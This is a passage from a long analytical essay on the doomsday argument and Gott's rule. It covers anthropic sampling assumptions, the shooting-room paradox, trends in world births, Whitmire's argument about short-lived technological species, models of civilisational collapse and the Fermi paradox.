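Bayes' theorem requires a prior, meaning the probabilities you assign before you see the evidence. Gott's derivation seems to do without one, but a prior is hidden inside it. In a letter to *Nature* criticising the rule, P. Buch set out a Bayesian version, which Gott accepted. Before you learn a thing's age, let the probability density of its total duration be proportional to 1/T. This is the *Jeffreys prior*, after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, and it gives the same probability to every doubling of duration. A lifetime of between one and two years is as likely as one of between one and two million years. If the thing lasts for T, the density of any particular age is also 1/T. Multiplying the two gives 1/T² for all durations longer than the present age, and so

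P(T > X) = t_past / X

which is Gott's rule again.

Caves argues that this leaves out a step, because something that lasts longer is more likely to be in progress when you happen to arrive. Finding it in progress should therefore already have raised the probability of each total duration T in proportion to T, which cancels the factor of 1/T from learning its age. You learn from the age only that the thing didn't end sooner, so you should keep your earlier relative probabilities for longer durations.

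On this account, the rule follows only from a prior proportional to 1/T², which is right for something whose risk of ending in any year is one divided by its age in years. For industrial civilisation, that risk would be about 0.3% this year and half that by 2352. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons have made the last eighty years more dangerous than the eighteenth century has a different prior, and being typical does not require them to change it.

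Caves gives examples of the errors that follow when we ignore what we know. Suppose you walk in on a woman's 50th birthday party. Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Or suppose you wake up in a locked room next to a timer that will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and it shows that 20 minutes have passed. You know that you have ten minutes left, but the rule gives you only a two-thirds chance of having at least that long.

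Caves also challenged Gott to bet on the rule. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department and chose the six that were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Under the rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott should have expected to make $3,000 in total. Gott replied that he didn't do bets, and objected that the rule works for a random dog from the whole list, while the oldest dogs are special by definition. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs were dead by the middle of 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

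Gott's objection is fair when applied to the dogs. In a group chosen without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives, and Caves agrees that the rule holds for something in progress whose age you don't know. But that means the rule can't turn a known age into a forecast. We have one industrial civilisation and know roughly how old it is, so it is more like a particular dog of known age than a randomly chosen one.

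Monton and Kierland reply that Caves is attacking a stronger claim than Gott made. Gott offers the rule for cases in which we have no other evidence about how long a thing will last, and accepts that such evidence should override it. Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to a park on another planet, where a clock beside each geyser shows how long it has been erupting. The visitor, who knows nothing about geysers, wouldn't be surprised to see one stop after a few minutes, but would be amazed to arrive just as one stopped after millions of years. So the older geyser probably has longer to go. They also cite a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that the Jeffreys prior is the only one that treats all scales of time alike, which suits a visitor who has no idea whether eruptions last for minutes or millennia.

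The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks this still assumes too much. For all the visitor knows, most of the old geysers started together and are now due to stop. Sober holds that we need evidence to claim that our moment is random, and that someone without data should collect some. This is good advice about geysers, but nobody can yet follow it for industrial civilisations, because we know of only one.

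Caves and Gott disagree less than the offer of a bet suggests. Caves concedes that Gott's rule is the best available when you can't identify any time scale for the thing in question. Gott says he uses the Jeffreys prior because he doesn't know the time scale, not because he thinks there is none. They still disagree on how much we know about the time scale.

If energy use keeps growing at its historical rate, it will reach the waste-heat limit in about 414 years. Yet Gott's rule gives a 44% chance that a growth phase which began in 1700 will last longer than that. We should go by the physics here, which rules out most of the long growth phases that the rule allows. Nobody has a comparable limit for an industrial civilisation that stops growing and settles on a plateau, so Gott's assumption of ignorance is easier to accept in that case. But the rule then gives an interval from 8 years to nearly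 13,000 for the time left, which is compatible with almost every view of the future.

### Applying the argument to itself

In 1997, the mathematicians Peter Landsberg and Jeff Dewynne applied the doomsday argument's reasoning to the argument itself and raised the odd objection that it predicts its own refutation. They had earlier helped to test Gott's rule on Britain's Conservative government. In 1993, when the party had been in power for 14 years, they and a colleague forecast that it would stay there for between 4.3 months and 546 years more. Voters removed it in 1997, as Gott was pleased to note.

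Gott's rule can also be applied to the argument itself. Carter proposed it 43 years ago, so the rule gives an even chance that people will stop defending it by 2069. The chance that they will still be defending it in 873 years, Naudé's median estimate of the time humanity has left, is 43/(43 + 873), or about 5%. Anyone who accepts the rule should therefore expect people to give up the argument long before humanity dies out. If they give it up because somebody refutes it, its forecast of our extinction loses its support.

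This objection is less damaging than it sounds. A sound argument can't be correctly refuted, however new it is, though people may lose interest in it. We also know something about how long philosophical disputes last, so by Gott's own condition we shouldn't apply the rule to them. But the objection does work against anyone who would apply the rule to everything, because they would have to explain why their own theory is exempt.

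### The missing growth rate

None of these calculations uses a current growth rate. Gott's rule would give the same 326 years to an industrial civilisation that had started in 1700 and had not grown since 1701. A species with a constant 134 million births a year would reach 117 billion births after 873 years, and Naudé's method would give it another 873 years, as it does for us. Past population growth affects the result by concentrating births in recent centuries, but it makes no difference whether the economy is now growing by 2% a year or not at all.

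Gott argues that we should expect to live in a century of many discoveries, because most people are born when population is high and people make discoveries. This sensibly explains what seemed odd about our position, and it doesn't require growth to end soon. He adds that we should doubt any discovery that would guarantee our descendants a billion-year future, because we would then more probably be among those descendants. But this is the doomsday argument again, and it would count just as heavily against a billion-year future for a species that had never discovered anything. To connect acceleration itself with an early end, we would have to show that growth tends to place most observers shortly before it stops.

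## How growth places most observers near its end

When births grow at a steady rate, a large share of all the people who ever live are born near the end of that growth. If births grow by 2% a year, they double every 35 years, and each 35-year period has about as many births as all the earlier ones put together. So if births then stop for good, about half of all the people who ever lived were born in the 35 years before the stop.

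More generally, let births grow at a continuous rate r until they stop. The share of all people born in the last D years is

1 − e^(−rD)

The median birth comes ln 2 / r before the end. At 2% growth, that is 35 years, and 90% of births fall in the last 115 years. These figures don't depend on how large the population became or how long it grew, provided it doubled many times.

The growth rate now matters, as it didn't under Gott's rule. Lacki notes that birth ranks are always spread evenly, but that in an exponentially growing population most people who measure its age live near the end. If a population grows at 2% a year for 1,000 years and then dies out, the median person is born 965 years in. Under Gott's rule, that person would expect the population to last about another 965 years, but only 35 are left.

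Hyperbolic growth ends more dramatically than exponential growth, but it can place a smaller share of people near the end. If births per year are proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of years left until the singularity, then the number of births between s = b and s = a is proportional to ln(b/a), so births are spread evenly over the logarithm of the time remaining. If growth runs from 10,000 years before the singularity to 10 years before it, a third of all births come in the first 9,000 years, a third in the next 900, and a third in the last 90. Exponential growth at 2% a year would put 83% of births in its last 90 years. The hyperbolic share is smaller because hyperbolic growth starts so slowly. The share also depends on when growth stops. If growth continued until one year before the singularity, half of all births would fall in the last 99 years.

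Actual births are less concentrated in recent times than either curve implies. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) reproduces the United Nations' yearly estimates, which add up to about 9.7 billion births from 1950 to 2025. That is 8% of the 117 billion people born so far. If births had always grown at 2% a year, the share would be 78%. Most births happened in the distant past because the population grew so slowly for so long.

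Leslie makes a more modest claim that fits these figures better. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (Leslie, 2010), he argues that if humans died out soon, roughly 10% of all the people who ever lived would be your contemporaries, which would make you "fairly ordinary". (With 8.2 billion people alive, the share is nearer 7%.) If humans instead spread across the galaxy, perhaps only one person in 100,000 would have lived as early as you.

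### A crash or a plateau

The formula for exponential growth assumes that nobody lives after the growth stops. To get evidence for that assumption, we have to compare it with the possibility that many people live after that point.

Let births grow at rate r to a peak of B a year. The whole growth phase then contains B/r births. If a plateau of P years follows at the peak birth rate, it adds B × P more, and the share of all people born during growth is

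(B / r) / (B / r + B × P) = 1 / (1 + rP)

With r = 2% and P = 10,000 years, this is 1 in 201. If growth ends in a crash, everyone is born during growth. Under SSA, then, living during growth favours the crash over the plateau by 201 to 1. Someone who started with a 1% probability for the crash should move to

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/201) ≈ 0.67

or about 67%. (SIA would cancel the whole shift.) The size of the peak drops out of the calculation, but the growth rate stays in. At 2% growth, the entire growth phase counts for only as much as 50 years of the plateau, even if it lasted for centuries.

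Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, argues that a fact you have always known can still be a reason to change your mind if you hadn't fully taken it into account. He uses an example from Leslie. Imagine that you are in an isolation chamber and don't know when you live. If you learned that you lived on the plateau, you would know that growth had not ended in a crash, so learning instead that you live during growth should make a crash more probable.

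This is a good reply, but it gives only the direction of the change. The size comes from SSA and from the assumed history of births, and the second of these is easy to correct. At the present birth rate, the human past counts for about 880 years of plateau and not for 50. The evidence for a crash over a 10,000-year plateau starting now is then

(880 + 10,000) / 880 ≈ 12

to 1, and a 1% probability rises to about 11%. That would still be an alarming result to get from the date alone. But most of the 201 came from assuming that births had grown at 2% throughout history.

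### The shooting room

There is a further problem with inferring that the end is probably near from the fact that most people live near it. Suppose births grow at 2% a year and everyone predicts the end within 115 years. Ninety per cent of these people will be right, but it does not follow that each of them should be 90% confident. If the only thing that can stop the growth is an accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, the chance of an accident within the next 115 years is only about 11%, whatever the date.

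Leslie's shooting-room puzzle has the same structure. An executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two dice. If he rolls double sixes, he kills everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise he lets them go and calls nine new people, then ninety, then nine hundred, and so on until he rolls double sixes. If the game ends in the second round or later, 90% of all the people who ever entered were in the last group and died, even though each of them faced a risk of only 1 in 36.

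Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, assign the two answers to two people. George is in the room, waiting for the dice, and puts his chance of dying at 1/36. His mother, Tracy, hears that the game has ended, but not whether he survived. She reasons that 90% of the players died and puts the chance that he did at 0.9. She knows only one thing that he doesn't, which is that the game has ended, and both of them were certain that it would.

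Bartha and Hitchcock first side with George. If everyone who might be called has a place in a queue, then whatever George's place is, the executioner who reaches it has a 1 in 36 chance of then rolling double sixes, and averaging over all the places doesn't change this. Tracy's 0.9 requires George to be equally likely to have any place in an infinite queue, which ordinary probabilities don't allow. They must add up to 1, but here they would add up to zero if each place had a probability of zero, and to infinity if each had the same positive probability.

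They also analyse a game with a final round, after which the executioner lets everyone go. Suppose there are at most two rounds, with one person in the first and nine in the second. In 1,296 such games, we should expect 36 of the first-round players to die. The other 1,260 games go to a second round, and double sixes come up in 35 of them, which kills 315 more people. So 12,636 people enter the room and 351 die, exactly 1 in 36. But only 386 people enter games that end in double sixes, and 351 of these die, or 91%. George should use 1 in 36. Tracy should use 91% if she hears that the game ended in double sixes, because this game could have ended without them.

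In longer games of this kind, about 97% of the people who enter are in a game that ends safely. Growth puts most of them in its last round, so they are near the end of the game, but it is a safe end rather than the one they feared.

#### Which probability should guide someone inside?

The philosopher William Eckhardt replaced the executions with bets that players lose on double sixes, and argued that players shouldn't consider themselves typical until they have lost. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* objects that such a player bets on a 3% chance of losing while knowing that she will think it was 90% once the game is over. She should already believe what she knows she will reasonably believe later.

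The same paper finds a fault in Bartha and Hitchcock's first answer. Ordinary probabilities for an infinite queue must favour the early places. If everyone in a large enough group shares these probabilities, a bookmaker can offer each person a bet that seems fair and be sure of taking money from the group as a whole. Bartha and Hitchcock's second answer uses an unusual kind of probability to make all the places equally likely, but the paper argues that this gives the wrong odds for how many rounds remain.

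The paper traces the paradox to the expected number of players, which is infinite whenever a group's chance of survival is at least one in ten. When the authors change the rules so that players survive only on double sixes, the expected number is finite and the paradox disappears. Similarly, if a population could grow at 2% a year for ever, with an annual risk of ending of 2% or less, its expected number of births would be infinite. Waste heat alone makes endless growth impossible for people on Earth, so the game with a final round is the better model of our situation.

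The game still differs from human history in that its queue contains people who exist whether or not the executioner calls them, while there is no queue of people waiting to be born. Bostrom shows why this matters with a world of a thousand people, in which a coin toss creates either one more person or ten more. If you learn that the toss created you, ten is about ten times as likely as one, because you could easily have been one of the thousand. George's call is the same kind of evidence, since he is more likely to be called in a long game, and this offsets the fact that most players are in the last round.

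Without a queue, SSA gives no such offset. Suppose the game runs for up to 100 rounds, and people come into existence only when the executioner calls them. The game has a 94% chance of ending in double sixes, and about 90% of the players die if it does. SSA then gives George about an 85% chance of dying, although he knows the dice are fair and nobody has rolled them yet. This is very hard to believe, because if George knows the odds, he should surely use them.

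*Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) allows for something like this, mentioning a weakened form of the doomsday argument for a world that is probably indeterministic. If the number of people who will ever live still depends on chance, there is no settled total for us to be a random draw from. The argument is stronger if the future is largely settled and we just don't know it. For example, there may be a technology that every civilisation discovers and none survives. That would be a fact about the world now, and our uncertainty would be more like not knowing which urn we have drawn from.

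The puzzle changes again because we don't know the odds for our own civilisation. The economist Robin Hanson considered players who don't know whether they win only on double sixes or on any double. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Doomsday argument & Shooting Room* (Hanson, 1996), he suggested that Leslie's shift appears if the players can see how many people are in the room. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the number of people was irrelevant. But if players come from a queue, the number is relevant, and a crowded room is good news. Players in a group of ninety know that two earlier groups won, which is 36 times as likely if any double wins as if only double sixes do.

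### Technology grows but births do not

All these calculations depend on population growth. The growth that seemed to need explaining was in technology and output, and population growth no longer tracks it.

The world had 91.8 million births in 1950 and 143.5 million in 1990. According to Statistics Times, births peaked at 146.1 million in 2012 and fell to 132.1 million by 2023. The UN expects them to rise slightly, to 135.7 million around 2041, and then fall to 110 million by 2100. There are now about 8% fewer births a year than in 1990, while an economy growing at 2% a year would have doubled over that time.

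Population is still growing because births outnumber deaths. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts the increase at 0.84% a year, down from a peak of 2.3% in 1963 (Our World in Data, 2025). But annual births have been roughly flat since the late 1980s, so a person born since then is about as likely to have been born early in that period as late in it. If we count births, the growth phase ended almost forty years ago and we are on a plateau, though perhaps a short one.

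For thousands of years, technology advanced slowly and mainly fed more people, so the number of observers grew with it. Then, in the account Naudé takes from the economist Oded Galor, technology began to advance fast enough to make education more valuable, and parents chose to have fewer children and educate them better. The link between technology and the number of observers therefore weakened when technological growth became fast enough to seem odd.

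The fall in births may have much further to go. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose model has population peaking in 2056, think global fertility is probably already below the level that replaces each generation. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they report country-specific downward trends in 219 of the 236 countries they studied, with none levelling off. They conjecture that the cause is modernity, which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. If so, the progress that is supposed to place most people near its end is also reducing the number of people.

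A slow decline in births, like a crash, would leave few people still to be born, which weakens the case for a crash in another way. The UN projects that births will fall by about 0.35% a year between 2041 and 2100. If they kept falling at that rate, about 40 billion more people would be born, and we would be roughly three-quarters of the way through all human births. Births would halve only every two centuries, so there could still be people thousands of years from now.

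Now compare three futures: a crash today, a decline of this kind, and a plateau of 10,000 years at the present birth rate. Start with a 1% probability for the crash and divide the rest equally between the other two. Under SSA, the probabilities become

| Future | Total births | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 117 billion | 1% | 2.4% |
| Decline | 157 billion | 49.5% | 88% |
| Plateau | 1,442 billion | 49.5% | 9.6% |

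The starting probabilities are made up, but the comparison between crash and decline doesn't depend on them. SSA favours the crash over the decline by only 1.3 to 1, because their totals are close. Most of the probability the plateau loses goes to a future in which people continue to have small families.

### Counting something other than people

To keep technological growth at the centre of the argument, we have to give equal weight to something other than births. Lacki points out that the clock in Gott's rule need have nothing to do with observers. The choice of clock makes a great difference to the evidence for a crash over a 10,000-year plateau that starts now:

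| What gets equal weight | Evidence for a crash |
|---|---|
| Births, if they had always grown at 2% | 201 to 1 |
| Births, on the actual figures | 12 to 1 |
| Years since 1700 | 32 to 1 |
| Years since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 1.03 to 1 |
| Output, if it had always grown at 2% | 201 to 1 |
| Doublings of output | 1 to 1 |

Weighting years makes most sense for an outside observer. An astronomer who detected a civilisation at a random point in its history would be more likely to find it on a plateau if the plateau was long, however many people lived there. But no astronomer picked our date, and people who live in a civilisation don't sample its years evenly when their numbers change. Weighting years also removes the crowding of observers near the end of growth, which is what made growth relevant. A random year between the start of growth and its end is as likely to be early as late, whatever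 the growth rate.

Weighting moments of experience is closer to SSA. Someone who lives for eighty years has more occasions to wonder about the future than someone who dies at thirty, so it is reasonable to count years of life instead of births. This helps the argument a little, because population is still growing when births are not. But population grows by only 0.84% a year, much more slowly than technology advances, and the rate is falling.

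Weighting by economic output would restore both the crowding near the end and the 201 to 1 figure, at least if output grew at a steady 2%. Half of everything ever produced would then come from the last 35 years before growth stopped. This weighting made some sense when more output meant more people. Today it would count someone whose income doubles as two observers, and give a person in a rich country many times the weight of a person in a poor one. It is hard to see why higher output should make us more likely to find ourselves in a particular time or place.

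We could instead give each state of technology equal weight, for instance by counting every doubling of output once, as an astronomer cataloguing the stages of civilisation might. A plateau contains no doublings, even if it lasts for a million years, so we should expect to find ourselves living during growth whether or not a plateau follows. The fact that we do would then not be evidence of a coming crash.

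## Applying the principle to technological species

Whitmire counts species rather than people, years or output. His reference class is every technological species that exists now, anywhere in the universe, and he assumes that humans are a typical member. He defines a technological species as a biological species that has electronic devices and can significantly affect its planet's environment. Humans have met this definition for about 100 years.

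We are the first technological species on Earth, and we are early in our technological development. He argues that if both facts are typical of technological species, then most such species die out soon after acquiring modern technology and take their planet's biosphere with them.

### From a young species to a short lifetime

To estimate a typical lifetime from our age, Whitmire assumes that the ages of existing species form a bell curve with an average of 100 years and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 100 years. Roughly 95% of species are then less than 300 years old. Real ages can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so their distribution would have a longer tail than a bell curve. He therefore puts the typical lifetime at about 500 years or less.

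This figure comes mostly from the bell curve, which is a poor choice because a curve centred on 100 has more 100-year-old species than 50-year-old ones. A species has to be 50 years old before it can be 100, so if new species appear at a steady rate, the older group can't be larger. If every species lasted equally long, their ages would be spread evenly from zero up to that lifetime.

Whitmire also considers an even spread of ages. He calls us typical if our age falls within the middle 95% of the spread, and our age of 100 years, counted from the start of electronics, just meets that test if the spread runs from 0 to 4,000 years. This is Gott's rule applied to our electronic age, with an upper limit of forty times that age. We can therefore be typical in Whitmire's sense even if our technological lifetime is eight times as long as the one he gives.

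A short lifetime doesn't have to end in extinction either. He includes only biological species in his reference class because we would be atypical if most technological species were non-biological. But a species replaced by machines would leave that class just as an extinct one would, so we can't use the argument to distinguish a collapse from a transition.

### From being first to a ruined biosphere

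Whitmire gives the Earth's land animals about another 1.3 billion years before the planet gets too hot. Technological life became possible at the earliest when land animals appeared, 360 million years ago, and perhaps only with the forerunners of primates, 60 million years ago. If evolution needs as long again each time, the number of chances for a technological species to evolve, N, is between

(360 + 1,300) / 360 ≈ 4.6

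and

(60 + 1,300) / 60 ≈ 23

If technological species usually died out and left the biosphere intact, others would evolve after them, and we would have only a 1/N chance of being the first on our planet. But suppose that the first species usually ruins the biosphere so badly that no other has time to evolve. Then every technological species is the first on its planet. If we call this hypothesis H, Bayes' theorem gives

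P(H | we are first) = P(H) / (P(H) + (1 − P(H)) / N)

Whitmire starts with a probability of 1/2 for H, which simplifies the result to N/(N + 1). That is 0.82 for N = 4.6, 0.93 for N = 14 and 0.96 for N = 23. (The paper has a misplaced bracket in the denominator, which it prints as P(H) + (1 − P(H)/N). That would give 0.36 in the first case, but his results follow from the correct version.)

A starting probability of 1/2 for H is generous, because H requires much more than an ordinary mass extinction. Life took at most 30 million years to recover from the Permian–Triassic extinction, which killed about 96% of marine species. To leave no time for a successor, the damage would have to set evolution back by about 2.5 billion years, to before there was oxygen in the air. Whitmire suggests that a species might destroy the plants and plankton that produce oxygen. But he concedes that people would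 die out before the oxygen was gone, so some other process would have to keep removing it. Someone who starts with a 1% probability for H ends up with between 4% and 19%. Whitmire accepts that a low enough starting probability gives a low result.

The calculation also leaves out two other reasons why we might be first. One is that technological life rarely evolves even once on a planet. Whitmire replies that we would then expect to find ourselves near the end of the Earth's habitable period. He adds that high general intelligence evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes, so it can't be very hard to evolve.

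But a late arrival is likely only if technological life requires several unlikely steps in a row. A single unlikely step is equally likely to happen at any time, so its chance of happening as early as it did here is 1/N. He gives the rival of H the same chance, so he has no reason to leave out the single-step hypothesis. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, H ends up with a probability of N/(N + 2), or between 0.70 and 0.92.

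The first species might also survive for a very long time and prevent any other from evolving. Whitmire rejects this because he has already concluded that technological species are short-lived, so his conclusion about the biosphere depends on his conclusion about lifetimes. Even if he is right that biological species don't last, machines that replaced them could keep other species from evolving without harming the biosphere.

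### Why he rejects the doomsday argument

Whitmire thinks the doomsday argument rests on a mistake about sampling. In the Second World War, the Allies very accurately estimated how many tanks Germany had from the serial numbers on captured ones. This worked because the captured tanks were a sample of the tanks that existed. The Allies couldn't have used them to estimate how many tanks Germany would ever build. Similarly, he argues, you can't be a random draw from all past and future humans, because future humans aren't available to be drawn. He also argues that you couldn't have been Cleopatra, because you are a particular person who can only exist now.

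His own argument needs only species that already exist, and with some 10²² planets in the known universe, he thinks it safe to assume that there are at least 100 of them. This difference is real but answers only half of his objection. If you couldn't have been Cleopatra, then humanity in 2026 couldn't have been a species that has had electronics for a million years. No process sampled us from among the existing species, as the Allies sampled tanks by capturing them.

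Whitmire himself raises another worry, that a species will always ask about its future when it is young. If we asked again in 1,000 years, the same method would predict a lifetime of less than 5,000 years, and in a million years it would predict less than five million. He answers that this matters only if typical species survive that long, and that on his estimate almost none do, but this answer relies on the estimate that is in question.

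He also says that species are sure to ask this question soon after they acquire modern technology, and that they will all conclude that their kind is short-lived, whether or not this is true. That seems right, but it suggests using only species asking the question for the first time as the reference class. All of them are young, including any with a billion years ahead of them, so we could infer nothing from our own youth. Our youth can be evidence only if the reference class includes old species as well as young ones.

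### The over-representation of long-lived species

When we do include the old species, they can easily outnumber the young ones. Suppose that 99% of technological species last 500 years and 1% last a million, and that new ones appear at a steady rate. For every 100 species that arise, the 99 short-lived ones exist for a total of 49,500 years, while the single long-lived one exists for a million. So at any given time

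| Lifetime | Share of species that arise | Share of species that exist |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 99% | 5% |
| 1 million years | 1% | 95% |

Only about 5% of existing species are younger than 500 years, and only about 1% are younger than 100.

This helps Whitmire in one way, because if we are a random draw from existing species, our youth is evidence that long-lived species are even rarer than one in a hundred. If all species lasted 500 years, a random existing species would be about 21 times as likely to be less than a century old as it is in this mixture. By his 95% test, the average lifetime can't be more than 4,000 years, so at most about one species in 285 could last a million years.

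But it also conflicts with one of his examples. He says that the average lifetime could be long even if the typical one is short. In his example, 99% of species last 100 years and 1% last a billion, so the average is 10 million years and, on common estimates, about a million technological species exist in our galaxy. Nearly all of those would be extremely old, and only one in 100,000 would be as young as we are. Since his reference class is existing species, he should reject this example because it violates his own principle.

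Our prospects depend on how many young species go on to live long, and the number of old species around now doesn't affect this directly. In the mixture above, a 100-year-old species has a 1% chance of lasting a million years, although 95% of existing species will do so. If species arise at the same rate in two universes, and every species lasts 500 years in the first and a million years in the second, both contain the same number of 100-year-old species at any time. The second also has many older ones. SIA favours the second universe because it contains more species, and this exactly cancels the evidence from our species' youth. Whitmire's argument avoids reasoning about future humans, but it still requires the assumption that we are a random draw.

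### Models of collapse

Several models specify a cause of collapse, which the argument from typicality does not. In these models, a civilisation collapses because it grows fast, so growth becomes relevant to the argument again.

Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, simulated a civilisation that gets all its energy by burning fuel. They measured its technology by the carbon dioxide it has released. In the model, the birth rate rises with technology, and warming raises the death rate in proportion to the square of the temperature increase. They fitted the model to the Earth's population and temperature since 1820, then varied the planet's distance from its star and its original atmosphere.

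On most of the simulated planets that could support complex life, warming stopped population growth before the civilisation reached the largest population its planet could feed. The population then usually fell by a fifth within a few centuries, and on some hot planets within decades. In one run, on a planet slightly farther from its star than the Earth is from the Sun, the population peaked at 10.5 billion and halved over the next two centuries.

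In Savitch and colleagues' model, better technology makes collapse faster. Their parameter θ measures how much technology has sped up population growth by the time warming reaches the most that the civilisation can tolerate. When θ is large and the climate responds quickly, the time that collapse takes is proportional to 1/θ, so doubling θ halves it. With a larger θ, the civilisation enters its decline with more people, who are changing the climate faster.

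The model calculates when the population declines and how steeply, but the decline follows from the assumptions. In the model, nothing removes carbon dioxide from the air and the civilisation can't switch to another source of energy, so the planet keeps warming as long as anyone is left. Savitch and colleagues deliberately left out any response because they wanted to know how often civilisations would cause such a crisis, not how well they could manage it. They also assume that technology leads to more births, although on Earth births have levelled off as technology has advanced. Halving a population of 10.5 billion would still leave more people than were alive in 1980, which is far from extinction.

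Bologna and Aquino (2020) give a much gloomier forecast in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*. In their model, people cut down forests, the shrinking forests support fewer people, and the population peaks and then crashes. Energy use grows in random bursts, and the civilisation avoids collapse only if it can use the Sun's entire output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, before its population peaks. Even on their most optimistic assumptions, its chance of doing so is less than 10%.

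This result depends mostly on what counts as an escape. People in the model can't choose to cut down fewer trees or plant more, so they can avoid a crash only by capturing all the energy of a star. Bologna and Aquino are generous about how fast this could happen, since they let energy use double every two years during periods of growth, as the number of components on a computer chip once did. If energy use grew at its historical rate of 2.3% a year, reaching that level would take about 1,400 years.

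The setting they consider most realistic also conflicts with the population figure in their own paper. It allows 170 people per square kilometre of forest, so the remaining 40 million square kilometres could support 6.8 billion people. The paper puts the population at 7.5 billion, and it was still growing.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue more cautiously, and without a simulation, that exponential growth can't last, so a civilisation that grows that way must eventually slow down or collapse. They don't estimate how often each happens, but they note that some human societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have not grown exponentially.

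#### Burnout or a deliberate change of course

Slowing down might be harder than it sounds. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from research on cities, which found that wages, patents and crime rise faster than a city's population. They are proportional to N^β, where N is the population and β is about 1.2. Growth of this kind is faster than exponential and leads towards a singularity, so the city must make some major innovation before it runs out of resources. The innovation puts it on a new growth curve, which leads to another singularity, and the time available before the next one is roughly proportional to

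1 / N^(β − 1)

A larger city therefore has to innovate more often. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single giant city, which will eventually need innovations faster than it can produce them. The city then "burns out", unless its people have understood what is happening and chosen stability over growth, which Wong and Bartlett call a "homeostatic awakening". Their small examples are the ban on chemicals that destroy ozone and the fall in the number of nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000.

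With β = 1.2, however, the deadlines get closer together very slowly. A population has to grow 32-fold to halve the time between them. Growth from today's 8.2 billion people to the United Nations' projected peak of 10.3 billion would shorten it by less than 5%, so something other than population growth would have to bring on the crisis. Wong and Bartlett suggest that interactions between artificial agents might increase β. If it rose above 2, the deadlines would come so fast that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. They call this speculative and say there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis as a whole.

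Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that what is true of cities may not be true of a civilisation. Places at an earlier stage of growth can learn from those further along, and governments can regulate growth. Even cities don't all follow the pattern, since crime in Indian cities rises more slowly than population (β ≈ 0.87). They also think that the collapses of Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, which Wong and Bartlett cite, were local reorganisations in which other societies took over the resources and knowledge of each. This is limited comfort, because a worldwide collapse would leave no other society to take over. But it does mean history contains no example of the kind of burnout that the theory predicts.

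Wong and Bartlett's theory also fits badly with Whitmire's. They doubt that even a nuclear winter would leave a planet lifeless, and they expect that another species might then build a new civilisation. In that case we would again have to explain why we are the first. They also expect lifetimes to fall into two groups, short for civilisations that burn out and much longer for those that change course. Unless changing course is extremely rare, the long-lived group would make up most existing civilisations, and we would not be typical of them.

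### A modest plateau

The mediocrity principle can also support a long future in which not much happens. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) proposes that technology levels off somewhat above our own, without another leap as large as electricity, and that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations near that level. He calls this "radical mundanity". He rejects the possibility that we are the only civilisation in the Galaxy, because that would make us extraordinary. He guesses that there are about 100,000, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

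Corbet sees several signs that technology is levelling off. Computer chips are improving more slowly, energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, and research has found that papers and patents have become less disruptive. METR's figures on AI progress suggest the opposite, but his proposal could hold even if technology isn't slowing down yet. It requires a physical limit on technology at some modest level, and such a limit would apply to every civilisation, whatever its biology or politics.

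Corbet notes that if civilisations usually last much longer than we have had technology, nearly all of them are already on the technological plateau. If the plateau lasts a million years, we are among the youngest 0.01% of civilisations. He accepts that we live at an unusual time, but assumes that a typical galaxy contains civilisations and that their technology stays modest. Whitmire assumes that our time is typical, and accepts that technological species usually destroy their planets' biospheres. Both can appeal to the principle because it has no rule for deciding which of our features to treat as typical.

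### What the absence of visible aliens adds

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch where everybody was. By the usual estimates, an expanding civilisation could spread through the Galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. Ćirković cites calculations that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is about 6.4 billion years old, nearly 2 billion years older than the Earth. So if technological species were common, and some lasted and kept expanding, they should have reached us long ago, and their apparent absence is called the *Fermi paradox*.

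No search has found another technological species. Corbet notes that astronomers have never detected the same candidate radio signal twice. Two recent searches for Dyson spheres, structures that would capture most of a star's light, produced 54 and seven candidates, but none has been confirmed.

The empty sky is evidence against a future in which civilisations commonly last, expand and remain visible, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the alternatives. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that it counts against exponential expansion across the Galaxy, but that civilisations that grow slowly or have collapsed could still be numerous. Wong and Bartlett say that we would see the same thing whether nearly all civilisations burn out or nearly all change course. In Corbet's account, civilisations lose interest in exploring after meeting perhaps 100 others, so they don't fill the Galaxy either.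 If each of these accounts makes an empty sky about equally likely, then by Bayes' theorem, seeing one doesn't help us tell which is right.

Technological species may also hardly ever arise. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (Bertolami, 2025) reports estimates ranging from as few as 20 to as many as 50 million civilisations that we could communicate with in the Galaxy, so the number is very uncertain. Whitmire's argument requires only 100 technological species in the entire universe, and with so few we would expect to see nobody even if each lasted a billion years. The absence of aliens therefore supports short lifetimes only if such species arise often.

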